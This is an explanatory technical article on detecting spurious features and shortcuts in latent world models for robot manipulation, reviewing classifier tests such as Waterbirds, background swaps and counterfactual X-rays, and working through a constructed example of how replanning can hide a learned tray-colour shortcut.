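# Testing for spurious latent features in world models for robot manipulation

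## Latent world models and the features they can wrongly rely on

In robotics, a world model is a learned system that predicts how a scene will change if a robot takes a particular action. A robot that has to slide a box across a table can use one to compare several pushes before making any of them. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), requires a world model to predict the future and not only encode the present, to describe some aspect of the external scene, and to support questions about what would happen under different actions. A policy that maps observations directly to actions without forecasting outcomes does not meet this definition, and neither does a reward model, which only scores situations.

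Some world models predict whole video frames, but a latent world model predicts a latent state, which is a short list of numbers that summarises the image. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what the numbers represent. Wang and colleagues note that such models plan efficiently but make it hard to see the structure that determines whether a prediction is physically plausible. A latent world model can therefore predict accurately while relying on an irrelevant feature. For example, if the drawer in the training videos opened only while a lamp was on, the model may use the lamp to predict whether a drawer will open.

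Researchers have tests for this kind of fault in image classifiers. Whether those tests work on a model that a robot uses to choose its actions depends on how the model gets from an image to an action.

### From image to action

The encoder, E, is a network that turns a camera image o into a latent state:

z = E(o)

The predictor, P, takes that state and a candidate action a, and forecasts the next latent state:

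z′ = P(z, a)

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that encodes an image of 224 by 224 pixels (about 150,000 numbers across three colour channels) as a latent state of 192 numbers. Training needs only recorded images and the actions between them. At each step, the model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the encoding of the next image, ‖P(zₜ, aₜ) − E(oₜ₊₁)‖².

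Used alone, this objective has a useless solution in which the encoder maps every image to the same numbers and the prediction error is zero. Researchers call this collapse, and model designs differ largely in how they prevent it. The objective also favours features that are easy to predict, such as a still background. If the background differs between recordings but never moves within one, encoding it keeps the latent states distinct while adding almost no prediction error. Maes and colleagues saw something similar early in training, when images decoded from their model's latent states showed mainly slow features, the parts of a scene that change little over time.

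To give the robot a task, the user supplies a picture of the desired result, and the encoder turns it into a goal latent, g. Starting from the current state z₀, the predictor runs forward through a sequence of n actions to a final state zₙ. The cost of the sequence is the squared distance between the two:

C = ‖zₙ − g‖²

Everything the encoder puts into the latent state counts towards this distance, in proportion to how far it differs from the goal, because the formula has no terms specific to the box or the gripper.

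The planner searches for actions with a low cost. A common choice is the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random action sequences from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), runs each through the predictor and computes its cost. It keeps the few sequences with the lowest cost, called elites, adjusts the centre and width of the distribution to fit them, and draws again. For a block-pushing task, Maes and colleagues drew 300 sequences per round, kept 30, and ran up to 30 rounds, so a single plan could involve 9,000 simulated futures. The sequences usually improve over the rounds, but the method does not guarantee finding the best one.

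The robot then executes the first few actions of the plan, takes a new image and plans again. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compared this closed-loop control with executing the whole plan without taking new images. In a task that required steering through a door in a wall, replanning raised the success rate from 74 to 96 percent. Replanning helps because each new image corrects forecasts that have drifted. It protects much less against an encoder that misrepresents every new image in the same way.

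### Four models that recur

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, which includes a decoder that rebuilds the camera image from the latent state. This pushes the latent state to retain whatever fills the picture, useful or not. An actor network trained on trajectories simulated in latent space picks each action directly, without search.

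*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) trains a world model without a decoder. The model learns to predict the next latent state, the reward, and the value (the total reward still to come). The planner searches for actions with high predicted reward rather than actions predicted to match a goal image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but lists robustness as an open problem.

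DINO-WM uses a frozen encoder, DINOv2, which was pretrained on a large set of general images, and trains only the predictor on robot data. When Zhou and colleagues also trained the predictor with an image-reconstruction loss, success at block pushing fell from 92 to 80 percent. This is consistent with their concern that reconstruction teaches a model features the task does not need, but one ablation on one task cannot establish it.

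LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a model that learns by predicting future latent states rather than pixels. Its loss has two terms, the prediction error and a regulariser that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution to prevent them from collapsing to a point. PLDM, an older related model, uses a loss with seven terms for the same purpose.

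### Push-T

Many experiments on these models use Push-T, a small task in which a round pusher must move a T-shaped block across a flat surface into a target pose, touching it at a single point. The block slides and turns at once, and a push slightly off centre sends it the wrong way. Pete Florence and colleagues introduced the task in 2021, and *Diffusion Policy* (2023) made it popular. *Diffusion Policy* also includes a version for a physical robot, which must push the block into place and then move its arm out of the camera's view of the block.

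The usual simulated version of Push-T counts a run as a success when the block covers at least 95 percent of the target. The task is no longer hard by that standard. In *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics*, Xie, Chen and Goldberg (2026) had an AI coding agent write a controller that succeeded in all 200 test runs when it received the exact positions of the block and pusher, and in 97 percent when it used camera images. A publicly released diffusion policy, trained on 200 human demonstrations, succeeded in 62.5 percent. Push-T is still useful for studying world models because the simulator provides the true position of every object, and researchers can change the color of the block or background without changing the physics.

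World-model researchers usually use a goal-image version of the Push-T task. In Zhou and colleagues' setup, both the pusher and the block must match a target picture that is reachable within 25 steps. The green T that marked the target in the original task is still drawn on the surface, but only as a visual anchor. DINO-WM had a 90 percent success rate on this version, compared with 30 percent for DreamerV3 and zero for TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 was at a disadvantage because its latent state depends on rewards, and the training data contained none.

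The leftover green T also shows how easily a misleading regularity can get into a data set. The training data consist of expert demonstrations replayed with added noise, and the experts were pushing the block towards the green T. A predictor could therefore lower its training error a little by predicting that the block drifts towards that spot whatever the pusher does. Whether any trained model does this has to be tested, and a high success rate on similar data would not settle it.

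### Spurious features, distractors and unfamiliar inputs

A cue is any identifiable feature of the input that a model might use, such as the colour of a block, the texture of a table, or a word in a command. A spurious feature is a cue that was correlated with the right answer in training but did not determine it. A shortcut is a learned dependence of the model's output on a spurious feature. Because a shortcut is a property of the trained model, a data set can contain a spurious feature that a given model does not rely on.

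The standard account of shortcuts comes from image classification. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but performed at chance when position no longer matched shape, because it had learned to classify by position. A convolutional network, whose design makes it largely insensitive to position, would not have learned this shortcut, so whether a model learns a shortcut depends on its architecture as well as its data.

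Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test set exposes it. A shortcut passes that test because the held-out images contain the same coincidence. Only data that differ systematically from the training data can show whether a model relies on shape or position. In *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for testing world models, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that world-model benchmarks close to the training conditions cannot show whether a model has learned reusable dynamics or "merely exploitable correlations in the data".

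A world model's forecast is correct if it matches what actually happens to the scene under the chosen action. Following the definition, we can test for a spurious feature by changing the cue while keeping the physical situation and the action fixed, then checking whether the forecast of the physical outcome changes. Unlike a classifier's label, a world model's predicted latent state may rightly change with the cue, because if the background turns from grey to blue, a good model should forecast a blue background. The test must therefore compare what the latent states imply about the block, or which actions the planner chooses.

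Distractors and unfamiliar inputs can also impair a robot's performance, and the resulting failures can look like reliance on a shortcut. A distractor is a feature that is irrelevant to the outcome and uncorrelated with it, such as a coloured square pasted at random onto the camera image. It may hide the block or clutter the latent state, but it gives the model no false rule to learn. An unfamiliar input is one that lies outside the training data. For example, if every block in a data set is grey, the model cannot have learned a link between colour and how blocks move. If it then fails on a red block, the cause is the unfamiliar colour rather than a learned shortcut.

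The distinction matters because the three explanations call for different remedies, and a drop in success after a colour change is compatible with all of them. A shortcut should produce a more specific pattern of errors, one that follows the training correlation even when every value of the cue is familiar. For example, the model mistakes a star for a moon when the star is in the moon's usual corner.

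### Where a shortcut can sit

A world model that controls a robot has several components that run in sequence, unlike a classifier, which is usually a single network with a single output. A shortcut can arise in the encoder, the predictor, or the part that scores and selects actions.

An encoder has a shortcut when it infers a physical quantity from a cue, for instance when its encoded position for the block shifts with the table's texture. In LeWM, such a shortcut would come from the robot data. DINO-WM uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder, so its shortcuts would come from DINOv2's pretraining, and collecting more varied robot data would not change the encoder.

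Merely storing the cue is a different matter, and a simple case shows why. Suppose the latent state splits cleanly into a block part and a background part. The cost then splits too:

C = ‖block part of zₙ − block part of g‖² + ‖background part of zₙ − background part of g‖²

If the predictor carries the background forward unchanged and ignores it when forecasting the block, the background adds the same amount to every candidate plan's cost. This doesn't change how the plans rank, even when the goal image has a different background. The ranking can change when the latent state mixes information about the background and the block, as real latent states may. Finding a cue in the latent state is thus not enough to tell whether it affects the robot's behaviour.

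The predictor can go wrong even when the encoder is sound. Zhou and colleagues showed this by training their predictor with and without a mask that stops it from looking ahead. The predictor receives several past frames and learns to forecast the frame after each one, so with a history of three frames, two of the three answers are already among the inputs. Without the mask, it could "cheat during training by attending to future frames", which do not exist at test time. Success on Push-T without the mask fell from 76 percent with a history of one frame, where there is nothing to copy, to 36 percent with two and 8 percent with three. With the mask, success rose to 88 percent with two frames and 92 percent with three. The same frozen encoder was used throughout, so the fault was in the predictor. A leaked answer is cruder than a misleading background, but the pattern to look for is the same,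 in that the model relies on a regularity that held in training and is absent in use.

The last place is the scoring of actions. In DINO-WM and LeWM the cost is a fixed formula with nothing to learn, so it cannot acquire a shortcut of its own. It can still pass one on, since a cue that takes up much of the latent state also takes up much of the distance. TD-MPC2 has learned parts here. Its planner adds up predicted rewards along the sequence and a predicted value at the end:

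R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γⁿQ(zₙ, aₙ)

where R is the reward network, Q the value network, and γ a discount factor that shrinks later terms. If a lamp was always lit during successful training episodes, R or Q may have come to score the lamp, and the planner will then prefer actions that lead to lamp-lit states even if every forecast of the physics is correct. A policy network also proposes some of the candidate sequences, which gives a cue one more way in. In DreamerV3 the actor's choice goes straight to the robot, with no search over alternatives at the moment of acting that might overrule it.

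## How cue removal and shifted test sets work for image classifiers

Both kinds of test are easiest to understand in an image classifier, because it outputs only a probability for each class and every test image has a correct label. One kind edits an image to change a single cue, then compares the classifier's predictions before and after. The other uses unedited images from a test set in which the cue no longer goes with the correct label. The main methods date from 2019 to 2023 and are still used, although the classifiers in those early experiments are now old.

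### Changing one cue at a time

Let f(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to a chosen class for image x, and let x′ be the same image with one cue changed. The effect of the cue on that prediction is

effect = f(x) − f(x′)

Suppose a classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.90 for a duck on a lake, and 0.55 for the same duck pasted onto a forest floor. The effect of the background is then 0.35. This is a cue swap, in which the edited image x′ has a different value of the cue, here forest instead of water. In cue removal, x′ lacks the cue, for instance because the experimenter has painted the background black. The result for a single image may be unrepresentative, so experimenters average the effect over many images, or count how often the edit changes the predicted label from right to wrong.

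In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used both methods on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They sorted part of it into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and separated the main object in each picture from its background. Classifiers trained on backgrounds alone, with the object covered up, chose the right class for roughly 40 to 50 percent of images, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The background is therefore a predictive cue in this data, but this result does not show that an ordinary classifier, which is given the whole image, relies on it.

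To test how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from an image of a random class, and called this test set Mixed-Rand. Accuracy could fall from the original photographs to Mixed-Rand partly because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges that confuse the classifier. They therefore made a second set, Mixed-Same, by pasting each object onto a background from another image of its own class. The difference in accuracy between the two sets is called the background gap.

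| Test images | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes | ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Mixed-Same | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Mixed-Rand | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background gap | 14.3 points | 6.0 points |

The two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, each lose about 20 points of accuracy between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, so without the control they would look equally dependent on the background. The control shows that most of the second model's drop comes from the editing, and that its background gap is less than half the first model's. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer classes or greater number of images explained the smaller gap, and neither did.

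The gap essentially disappeared when a classifier was trained on images with randomised backgrounds. It scored 71.3 percent on Mixed-Same and 71.5 percent on Mixed-Rand, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 86.0 to 73.2 percent. Xiao and colleagues also report that 87.5 percent of objects had at least one background that made the classifier name the background's class. That figure comes from searching for the worst background and is not an error rate to expect in normal use.

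In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) measured background gaps of 14.1 points for a ResNet-50 and 13.1 points for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Both are older designs, so these results are weak evidence about the best current image models.

The result depends on what replaces the removed cue. One of Xiao and colleagues' classifiers scored 73.8 percent on Mixed-Same, 63.2 percent with black backgrounds and 53.6 percent with random ones. A misleading background lowered accuracy more than a missing one, as we would expect if the classifier uses the background as evidence. The comparison is loose, though, because black backgrounds also differ from those in the training photographs. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) describes controls with three different fills (black, white, and noise that is weaker at fine scales), which make it easier to see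 whether a result depends on one particular fill.

Removing a cue can also leave traces of it. When Xiao and colleagues covered an object with a rectangle, the rectangle's size still gave information about the object. A classifier trained only on objects against black backgrounds correctly classified about 23 percent of these images, twice the rate for guessing. Filling the hole with a neural network that generates plausible content would hide the rectangle, but they decided against it because such a network might have learned to fill a gap on a flower with an insect.

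### Generated counterfactual images

Some cues are hard to cut out of an image. Removing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray, for example, requires filling in the anatomy behind it. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses a generative model to do this, despite the risks. Its method, FastDiME, relies on a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic images by removing noise in many small steps.

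FastDiME first adds a moderate amount of noise to the X-ray, then removes it step by step while a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards having none. A penalty keeps the result close to the original. In the second half of the process, the method also identifies which region is changing and restores the original everywhere else. The result is a counterfactual image, which shows how the same chest might look without the pacemaker. Steering the image in the other direction adds a pacemaker. The classifier under test is run only on the finished pair, the original and its counterfactual.

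Weng and colleagues then checked whether the measured effect grows with the strength of the shortcut. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart on three sets of X-rays, in which 100, 75 or 50 percent of the patients with the condition had a pacemaker. In the 50 percent set the pacemaker carried no information about the diagnosis. On a balanced test set, they flipped the pacemaker in every image and averaged the absolute change in predicted probability:

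mean absolute change = (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)|

| Patients with the condition who had a pacemaker in training | Mean absolute change | Mean fall in probability when the pacemaker is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The balanced classifier in the bottom row had no link between pacemakers and disease to learn, yet removing the pacemaker still produced an absolute change of 0.12 in its predictions. The last column shows no net change on average, so the individual increases and decreases must have largely cancelled out, as side effects of the editing would. An absolute change of 0.12 is therefore closer to a noise floor than to evidence of a shortcut, and the 0.15 in the middle row would be unconvincing by itself. The signed average separates the middle and bottom classifiers much better.

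The same experiment shows what editing images adds to changing the test set. The classifier trained on the 100 percent set had an AUROC of 0.98 on test data with the same link and 0.58 on balanced data. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The drop shows that the classifier relied on a misleading feature of the data, but not that this feature was the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues point out that if pacemakers tended to occur together with text markers on the X-ray, either could be the shortcut. Changing only the pacemaker isolates its effect from that of the markers. This also requires no diagnoses for the new images, because it compares two predictions.

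The main weakness is that the generator learned from the same kind of data and may have absorbed the same correlation. If so, it could make the heart look healthier while erasing the pacemaker, and a lower predicted probability of disease would be correct. Weng and colleagues trained the steering classifier only on patients with disease and confined the edits to a small region, which reduces the problem but does not rule it out.

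### Waterbirds and the worst group

A distribution-shift split avoids generated images by changing how often cues and answers occur together. The standard example is Waterbirds, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each image shows a bird from one photo collection pasted onto a land or water background from another, and the classifier must say whether it is a landbird or a waterbird. In the training set, as Wang and Lu describe it, 95 percent of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. The 5,794 test images contain a more even mix. Bird and background together define four groups:

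| Bird | Background | Share of that bird's training images | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 95% | Landbird (right) |
| Landbird | Water | 5% | Waterbird (wrong) |
| Waterbird | Water | 95% | Waterbird (right) |
| Waterbird | Land | 5% | Landbird (wrong) |

A classifier that uses only the background scores 95 percent on a test set with the same proportions as the training set, and 50 percent on one with four groups of equal size. It scores 5 percent on a reversed-correlation split, where 95 percent of the birds are on the wrong background.

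If the new images only made the classifier less reliable, its accuracy would fall towards chance, which is about 50 percent for two equally common classes. Accuracy far below that means the classifier is systematically wrong, most likely because it still follows the old correlation. If half the test images keep that correlation and half reverse it, overall accuracy cannot separate the two cases, since both give about 50 percent.

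Real classifiers usually combine the bird and the background, so their errors are less extreme, and an overall average can hide them. Worst-group accuracy deals with this by taking the lowest of the group accuracies:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of accuracy(g)

In Wang and Lu's experiments, classifiers with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 96.8 percent on Waterbirds and 75.8 percent in the worst group. The gap was much larger on UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars and both the scene and a nearby object are spurious features. Average accuracy there was 94.7 percent, and accuracy in the worst of the eight groups was 47.7 percent.

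Sagawa and colleagues also used these groups for training. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. In Wang and Lu's comparison, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 91.0 percent, while average accuracy fell to 95.0 percent. Its main limitation, as Xiao and colleagues note, is that someone has to specify the spurious correlation precisely beforehand.

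The measure has the same limitation, and a low score on waterbirds on land doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier relies on the background. The classifier has seen few waterbirds on land, and those pictures may be harder for reasons unrelated to the background. Pasting the same test bird onto both land and water backgrounds, which is a cue swap, would settle whether the background lowers the score.

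### Which cue a network picks

All of these tests require guessing which cue to vary. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, looked for regularities that could guide this guess. They trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well. In a simplified version, every triangle is red and small, every square is green and medium-sized, and every ellipse is blue and large, so a network can score perfectly using shape, colour or size alone.

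The test images break up these combinations. If the network gives a small blue square the label it learned for large blue ellipses, it has followed colour. For each cue, Scimeca and colleagues calculated the share of all combinations in which the network's label matched that cue. With three classes, a network that follows only colour matches colour in 100 percent of combinations and every other cue in 33.3 percent, so a network cannot score highly on two cues at once.

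The study tested three kinds of network (a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer), each from ten random starting points. On simple shapes, all three relied on colour far more than on any other cue. The feed-forward network and the transformer used almost nothing else, while the convolutional network also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces the biases were weaker, but all three networks again shared the same order, relying most on ethnicity, then gender, then age.

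Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order to simplicity. A rule based on colour has a shorter description than one based on shape, and many more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. Colour is therefore a sensible cue to test first, at least where objects are as plain as these.

Testing a single cue can miss other shortcuts. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out of the competing cues, the networks relied on size instead. A model that passes a colour test after retraining may therefore have switched to another shortcut. On the faces, the three cues together did not account for the networks' perfect score on the familiar combinations, which suggests that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled.

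### Cues that persist inside the network

So far, every change has been to the input. An experimenter can also try to remove a cue's influence from the network's internal state, and Wang and Lu's main experiment tests how deep into the network this still works.

They begin with a pair of images, such as a waterbird on water and the same bird, pixel for pixel, on land. The classifier processes both, and Wang and Lu record its internal values at each layer. Then they run the first image again. At one chosen layer, they replace the values at the background's location with those from the second image, leave the rest alone, and let the network finish. Their score compares the result with the effect of changing the background in the input:

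W = (s(x) − s(replaced at this layer)) / (s(x) − s(x′))

Here, s is the classifier's raw score for the class it first predicted, before conversion to a probability. W is 1 if the replacement undoes the background's whole effect and 0 if it undoes none of it. Wang and Lu tested 17 points in a ResNet-50 and 13 in a vision transformer. They counted only pairs in which changing the background, or the nearby object in UrbanCars, lowered the raw score by at least 0.5. About half of the usable pairs met that threshold, so the results describe images on which the cue mattered.

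In 86 to 93 percent of these pairs, W fell to 0.2 or below and stayed there for at least three consecutive layers. The median starting point of this fall was 57 to 66 percent of the way through the network, depending on the data set and architecture. By then the cue's influence had spread to other parts of the internal state, so clearing its original location no longer removed it. Widening the replaced region delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Replacing a random region of equal size, or swapping one water scene for another, did not produce the same pattern.

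The vision transformer's design partly explains this pattern. The model computes its prediction from a separate summary vector that the experiment never replaces, so replacements near the end can have little effect. But the convolutional network has no such vector, and on Waterbirds it showed the pattern in 90.8 percent of pairs, compared with 93.1 percent for the transformer.

A common way to look for cues is to train a probe to detect them in the classifier's internal state. In a second experiment relevant to this approach, Wang and Lu used an erasure method that changes the internal values so that a linear probe can no longer recover the cue. The probe identified the cue's type with 92.4 percent accuracy before erasure. Its accuracy fell to 50.9 percent when they erased only at the cue's location and 50.4 percent when they erased everywhere, where chance is 50 percent. However, the classifier's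 predictions still differed from those for the cue-free image, by 28 and 27 percent of the original distance, respectively.

A cue can therefore still influence the decision when a probe for it performs at chance, so chance-level accuracy does not show that the model ignores the cue. The network may encode the cue in a form that a linear probe cannot detect, or the cue may have altered other values before it was erased. Some of the remaining distance could also come from damage done by the erasure, since the measure includes any departure from the cue-free prediction.

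### When such a test is valid

These experiments suggest five conditions that a test has to meet before a changed output counts as evidence of a shortcut.

1. **The experimenter names the cue in advance.** Someone has to decide what to edit or how to divide the test set into groups. A pass on one cue is no evidence about the others.

2. **The cue was correlated with the right answer in training.** Otherwise a changed output shows only that the model is sensitive to the edit. When experimenters plant the correlation themselves, they know its strength. In data collected for other purposes they have to measure it, as Xiao and colleagues did by training classifiers on backgrounds alone.

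3. **Changing the cue leaves the right answer unchanged.** Wang and Lu checked that pixels outside the background changed by no more than rounding error, compared the birds' features before and after, and inspected 100 pairs by eye for each editing method. If more than five percent failed the inspection, they revised the method and started again. For a world model, the corresponding requirement is that the edit must not alter the physics.

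4. **The altered input is still of a familiar kind.** Wang and Lu replaced backgrounds with other real backgrounds for this reason, since blacking them out would have created images unlike any in training. If some artefacts are unavoidable, a control with the same editing and an unchanged cue, like Mixed-Same, shows how much damage they do.

5. **The output can be scored against a known answer.** Two predictions for an edited pair are enough to show that a cue has influence, but only a correct answer shows whether the influence causes errors. Labels supply that answer for a classifier, and the true position of a block can do so for a world model.

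## A constructed example: a block whose weight goes with the colour of its tray

When a classifier follows a shortcut to the wrong label, the mistake immediately counts as a test error. A robot that replans after every action can try again, so it can finish a task even though its model's forecasts are wrong. The invented example below shows when this happens, using numbers small enough to check by hand.

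A robot pushes blocks along a straight line. Heavy blocks move 0.5 cm per unit of push and light blocks move 1.0 cm, but they look the same. In the training data, every heavy block sits on a dark tray and every light block on a pale one. The predictor has learned to predict movement from the tray's colour, so it forecasts 0.5 cm per unit on dark trays and 1.0 cm on pale trays, whatever the block. The colour is a spurious feature because it has no effect on friction. Each block starts 10 cm from its goal, and a run succeeds once the block is within 1 cm of it. After each push, the robot takes a new image, measures the remaining distance correctly and plans another push.

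A world model could plausibly judge weight by appearance. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which a model predicted that a heavy-looking object would stay in place when a lighter one moved into it. Inferring weight from appearance is usually sensible, and it goes wrong in this example only because the tray has no effect on the block's weight. Data can also be generated without a link between appearance and weight, as in *Nudge Before You Push* (2026), where the simulated pushes use masses drawn at random between 0.5 and 15 kg, independently of each object's size and appearance.

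### The distance left after each push

Let r₀ be the starting distance, m the true movement per unit of push, and m̂ the movement the model predicts. The robot pushes with r₀/m̂ units, because the model predicts that this will cover the whole distance. The block actually moves m × r₀/m̂, which leaves

r₁ = r₀ − m(r₀/m̂) = r₀(1 − m/m̂)

The next push multiplies the remaining distance by the same factor, so after k pushes

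r_k = r₀(1 − m/m̂)^k

The table also includes a neutral grey tray, which removes the colour cue. For this tray, we assume the model predicts 0.75 cm per unit, halfway between the two values it learned. A real network might predict something else for an unfamiliar colour. Negative distances mean the block has gone past the goal.

| Block and tray | m | m̂ | Factor | Distance left (cm) | Pushes needed |
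|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy on dark (training) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10, 0 | 1 |
| Light on pale (training) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 10, 0 | 1 |
| Heavy on pale (reversed) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1/2 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.63 | 4 |
| Light on dark (reversed) | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1 | 10, −10, 10, −10, … | never arrives |
| Heavy on grey | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 10, 3.33, 1.11, 0.37 | 3 |
| Light on grey | 1.0 | 0.75 | −1/3 | 10, −3.33, 1.11, −0.37 | 3 |

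With the trays reversed, the model is wrong about both blocks by a factor of two. A classifier that named the weight from the tray would get both wrong, but the robot fails only with the light block, which keeps moving from one side of the goal to the other. If half the blocks are heavy, overall success is 50 percent. Only separate results for each group, as in worst-group reporting, show that success is 100 percent for heavy blocks and zero for light ones.

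Both blocks still reach the target on the grey tray, so measuring task success after removing the colour cue does not reveal the shortcut. One-step prediction error does reveal it. For a push of 10 units on the grey tray, the model predicts a movement of 7.5 cm, but the heavy block moves 5 cm and the light one 10 cm. The error is 2.5 cm for each block, and it rises to 5 cm when the trays are reversed. It is zero on the training trays, so detecting the shortcut requires comparing errors between trays.

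The success rate would also be more informative if the robot were allowed fewer pushes. With a limit of three, the run with the heavy block on the pale tray fails, leaving the block 1.25 cm short of the target. With a limit of two, the grey-tray runs fail as well. Counting pushes would therefore expose the shortcut even when every run succeeds.

### Why one mistake corrects itself and the other does not

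The remaining distance shrinks only if the factor 1 − m/m̂ lies between −1 and 1, which means

0 < m/m̂ < 2

If the model overestimates the movement by any amount, the robot will still get the block to the goal, though slowly. If it predicts half the true movement or less, the block never settles there. For the light block on the dark tray, the model predicts exactly half. Had the block moved 0.9 cm per unit, the swings would have shrunk and it would have arrived after eleven pushes. At 1.1 cm per unit, the swings would have grown to 12 cm and then 14.4 cm.

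Engineers know this result from chip manufacturing, where a controller adjusts a machine's settings after each run. Wang and He, in *EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating*, give the condition for a controller whose estimated gain (the output produced per unit of input) stays fixed:

0 < (true gain / estimated gain) × w < 2

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the newest measurement, and the tray robot corresponds to w = 1. *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (Ai, Wong and Jang, 2015) writes the same mismatch as a ratio ξ, with the controller's internal error multiplied by 1 − ξw on each run. It also cites an earlier finding that the estimated gain "must not be too small" relative to the true one.

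If the robot carries out only half of each planned push (w = 0.5), the factor for the light block on the dark tray becomes 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and the block arrives in a single push. The heavy block on the pale tray needs nine. Both reversed cases now succeed, so a test with a generous limit on pushes would miss the shortcut. The light block even arrives sooner on the wrong tray than on the right one, where it needs four pushes.

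Memory could also hide the shortcut. *PhyPush* (2026) presents a method that estimates an object's mass and friction from one push. If the tray model did the same and corrected m̂ after its first push, the light block would go from 10 cm to −10 cm and then to the goal. The first push is therefore the clearest test for the shortcut, because the robot has no other evidence about the weight yet.

### How far replanning hides errors in practice

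*AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the performance lost by reusing an old plan instead of replanning at every step. The bound grows with the accumulated prediction error and with how strongly the physical system amplifies small deviations. This suggests running a shortcut test without replanning. In the tray example, a single push leaves the block between 3.3 and 10 cm from the goal in all four mismatched cases, so all four would fail.

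Some tasks still fail with replanning. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured its effect on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks, which took an expert 16 to 53 steps. Replanning from new observations raised the success rate from 23 to 30 percent when the planner looked five steps ahead, and from 36 to 52 percent when it looked thirty steps ahead. The tray robot's situation is easier because every plan it considers is long enough to reach the goal. I therefore expect replanning to hide shortcuts best in short tasks like this one, although these experiments measured prediction errors in general, not shortcuts.

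Low prediction error doesn't guarantee success either. In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026), the SALT model had 1.48 to 2.19 times the one-step error of LeWM but a higher success rate in all four environments. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of LeWM on TwoRoom, a navigation task. With nearby goals, success rose from 78 to 94 percent as prediction error fell. With distant goals and a larger step budget, the least accurate version succeeded in 80 percent of runs, and the two more accurate versions succeeded in 14 and 26 percent.

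Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, came closer to changing m̂ directly. They rescaled part of the predicted difference between one action and another in trained models, without changing the weights. Removing that part entirely raised the error and lowered success in all nine settings. Halving it on Reacher, a task with a jointed arm, raised the standard model's five-step error but also raised its average success. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, two versions with nearly equal five-step errors succeeded in 80 and 68 percent of runs. That gap is only six runs out of 50, from one trained model, but it fits the wider pattern. Prediction error can show that a forecast depends on the tray, but a separate test is needed to show whether that dependence makes the robot fail.

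### When the tray's shade leaves the plan unchanged

A background that the latent state stores separately does not change how plans rank, and the tray gives a numerical case. Suppose the latent state consists of the block's position x and the tray's shade s, and that no push changes the shade. With the goal at 10 cm and a goal picture of shade s_g, the planning cost is

C = (xₙ − 10)² + (s − s_g)²

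If s is 0 and s_g is 4, a plan that ends at 9 cm has a cost of 17 instead of 1, and a plan that ends at 6 cm has a cost of 32 instead of 16. The cross-entropy method ranks candidates by this cost alone, as *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out, so it picks the same push.

The shade need not have a number of its own for this to work. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, derive the general rule. If the same shift d enters every predicted final state, the difference in cost between candidates i and j changes by

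2⟨d, pᵢ − pⱼ⟩

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the predicted final states and the brackets denote the inner product. This is zero when the shift is at right angles to the difference between the candidates, however large the shift is. Otherwise the ranking can change.

Suppose a dark tray makes the encoder place the block 2 cm too far back. If the goal picture shows the same tray, the two shifts cancel. If the goal picture shows a pale tray, the cost becomes (xₙ − 2 − 10)², which is lowest at 12 cm. The robot leaves the block 2 cm past the goal, and replanning doesn't help because the encoder misplaces the block in every new image.

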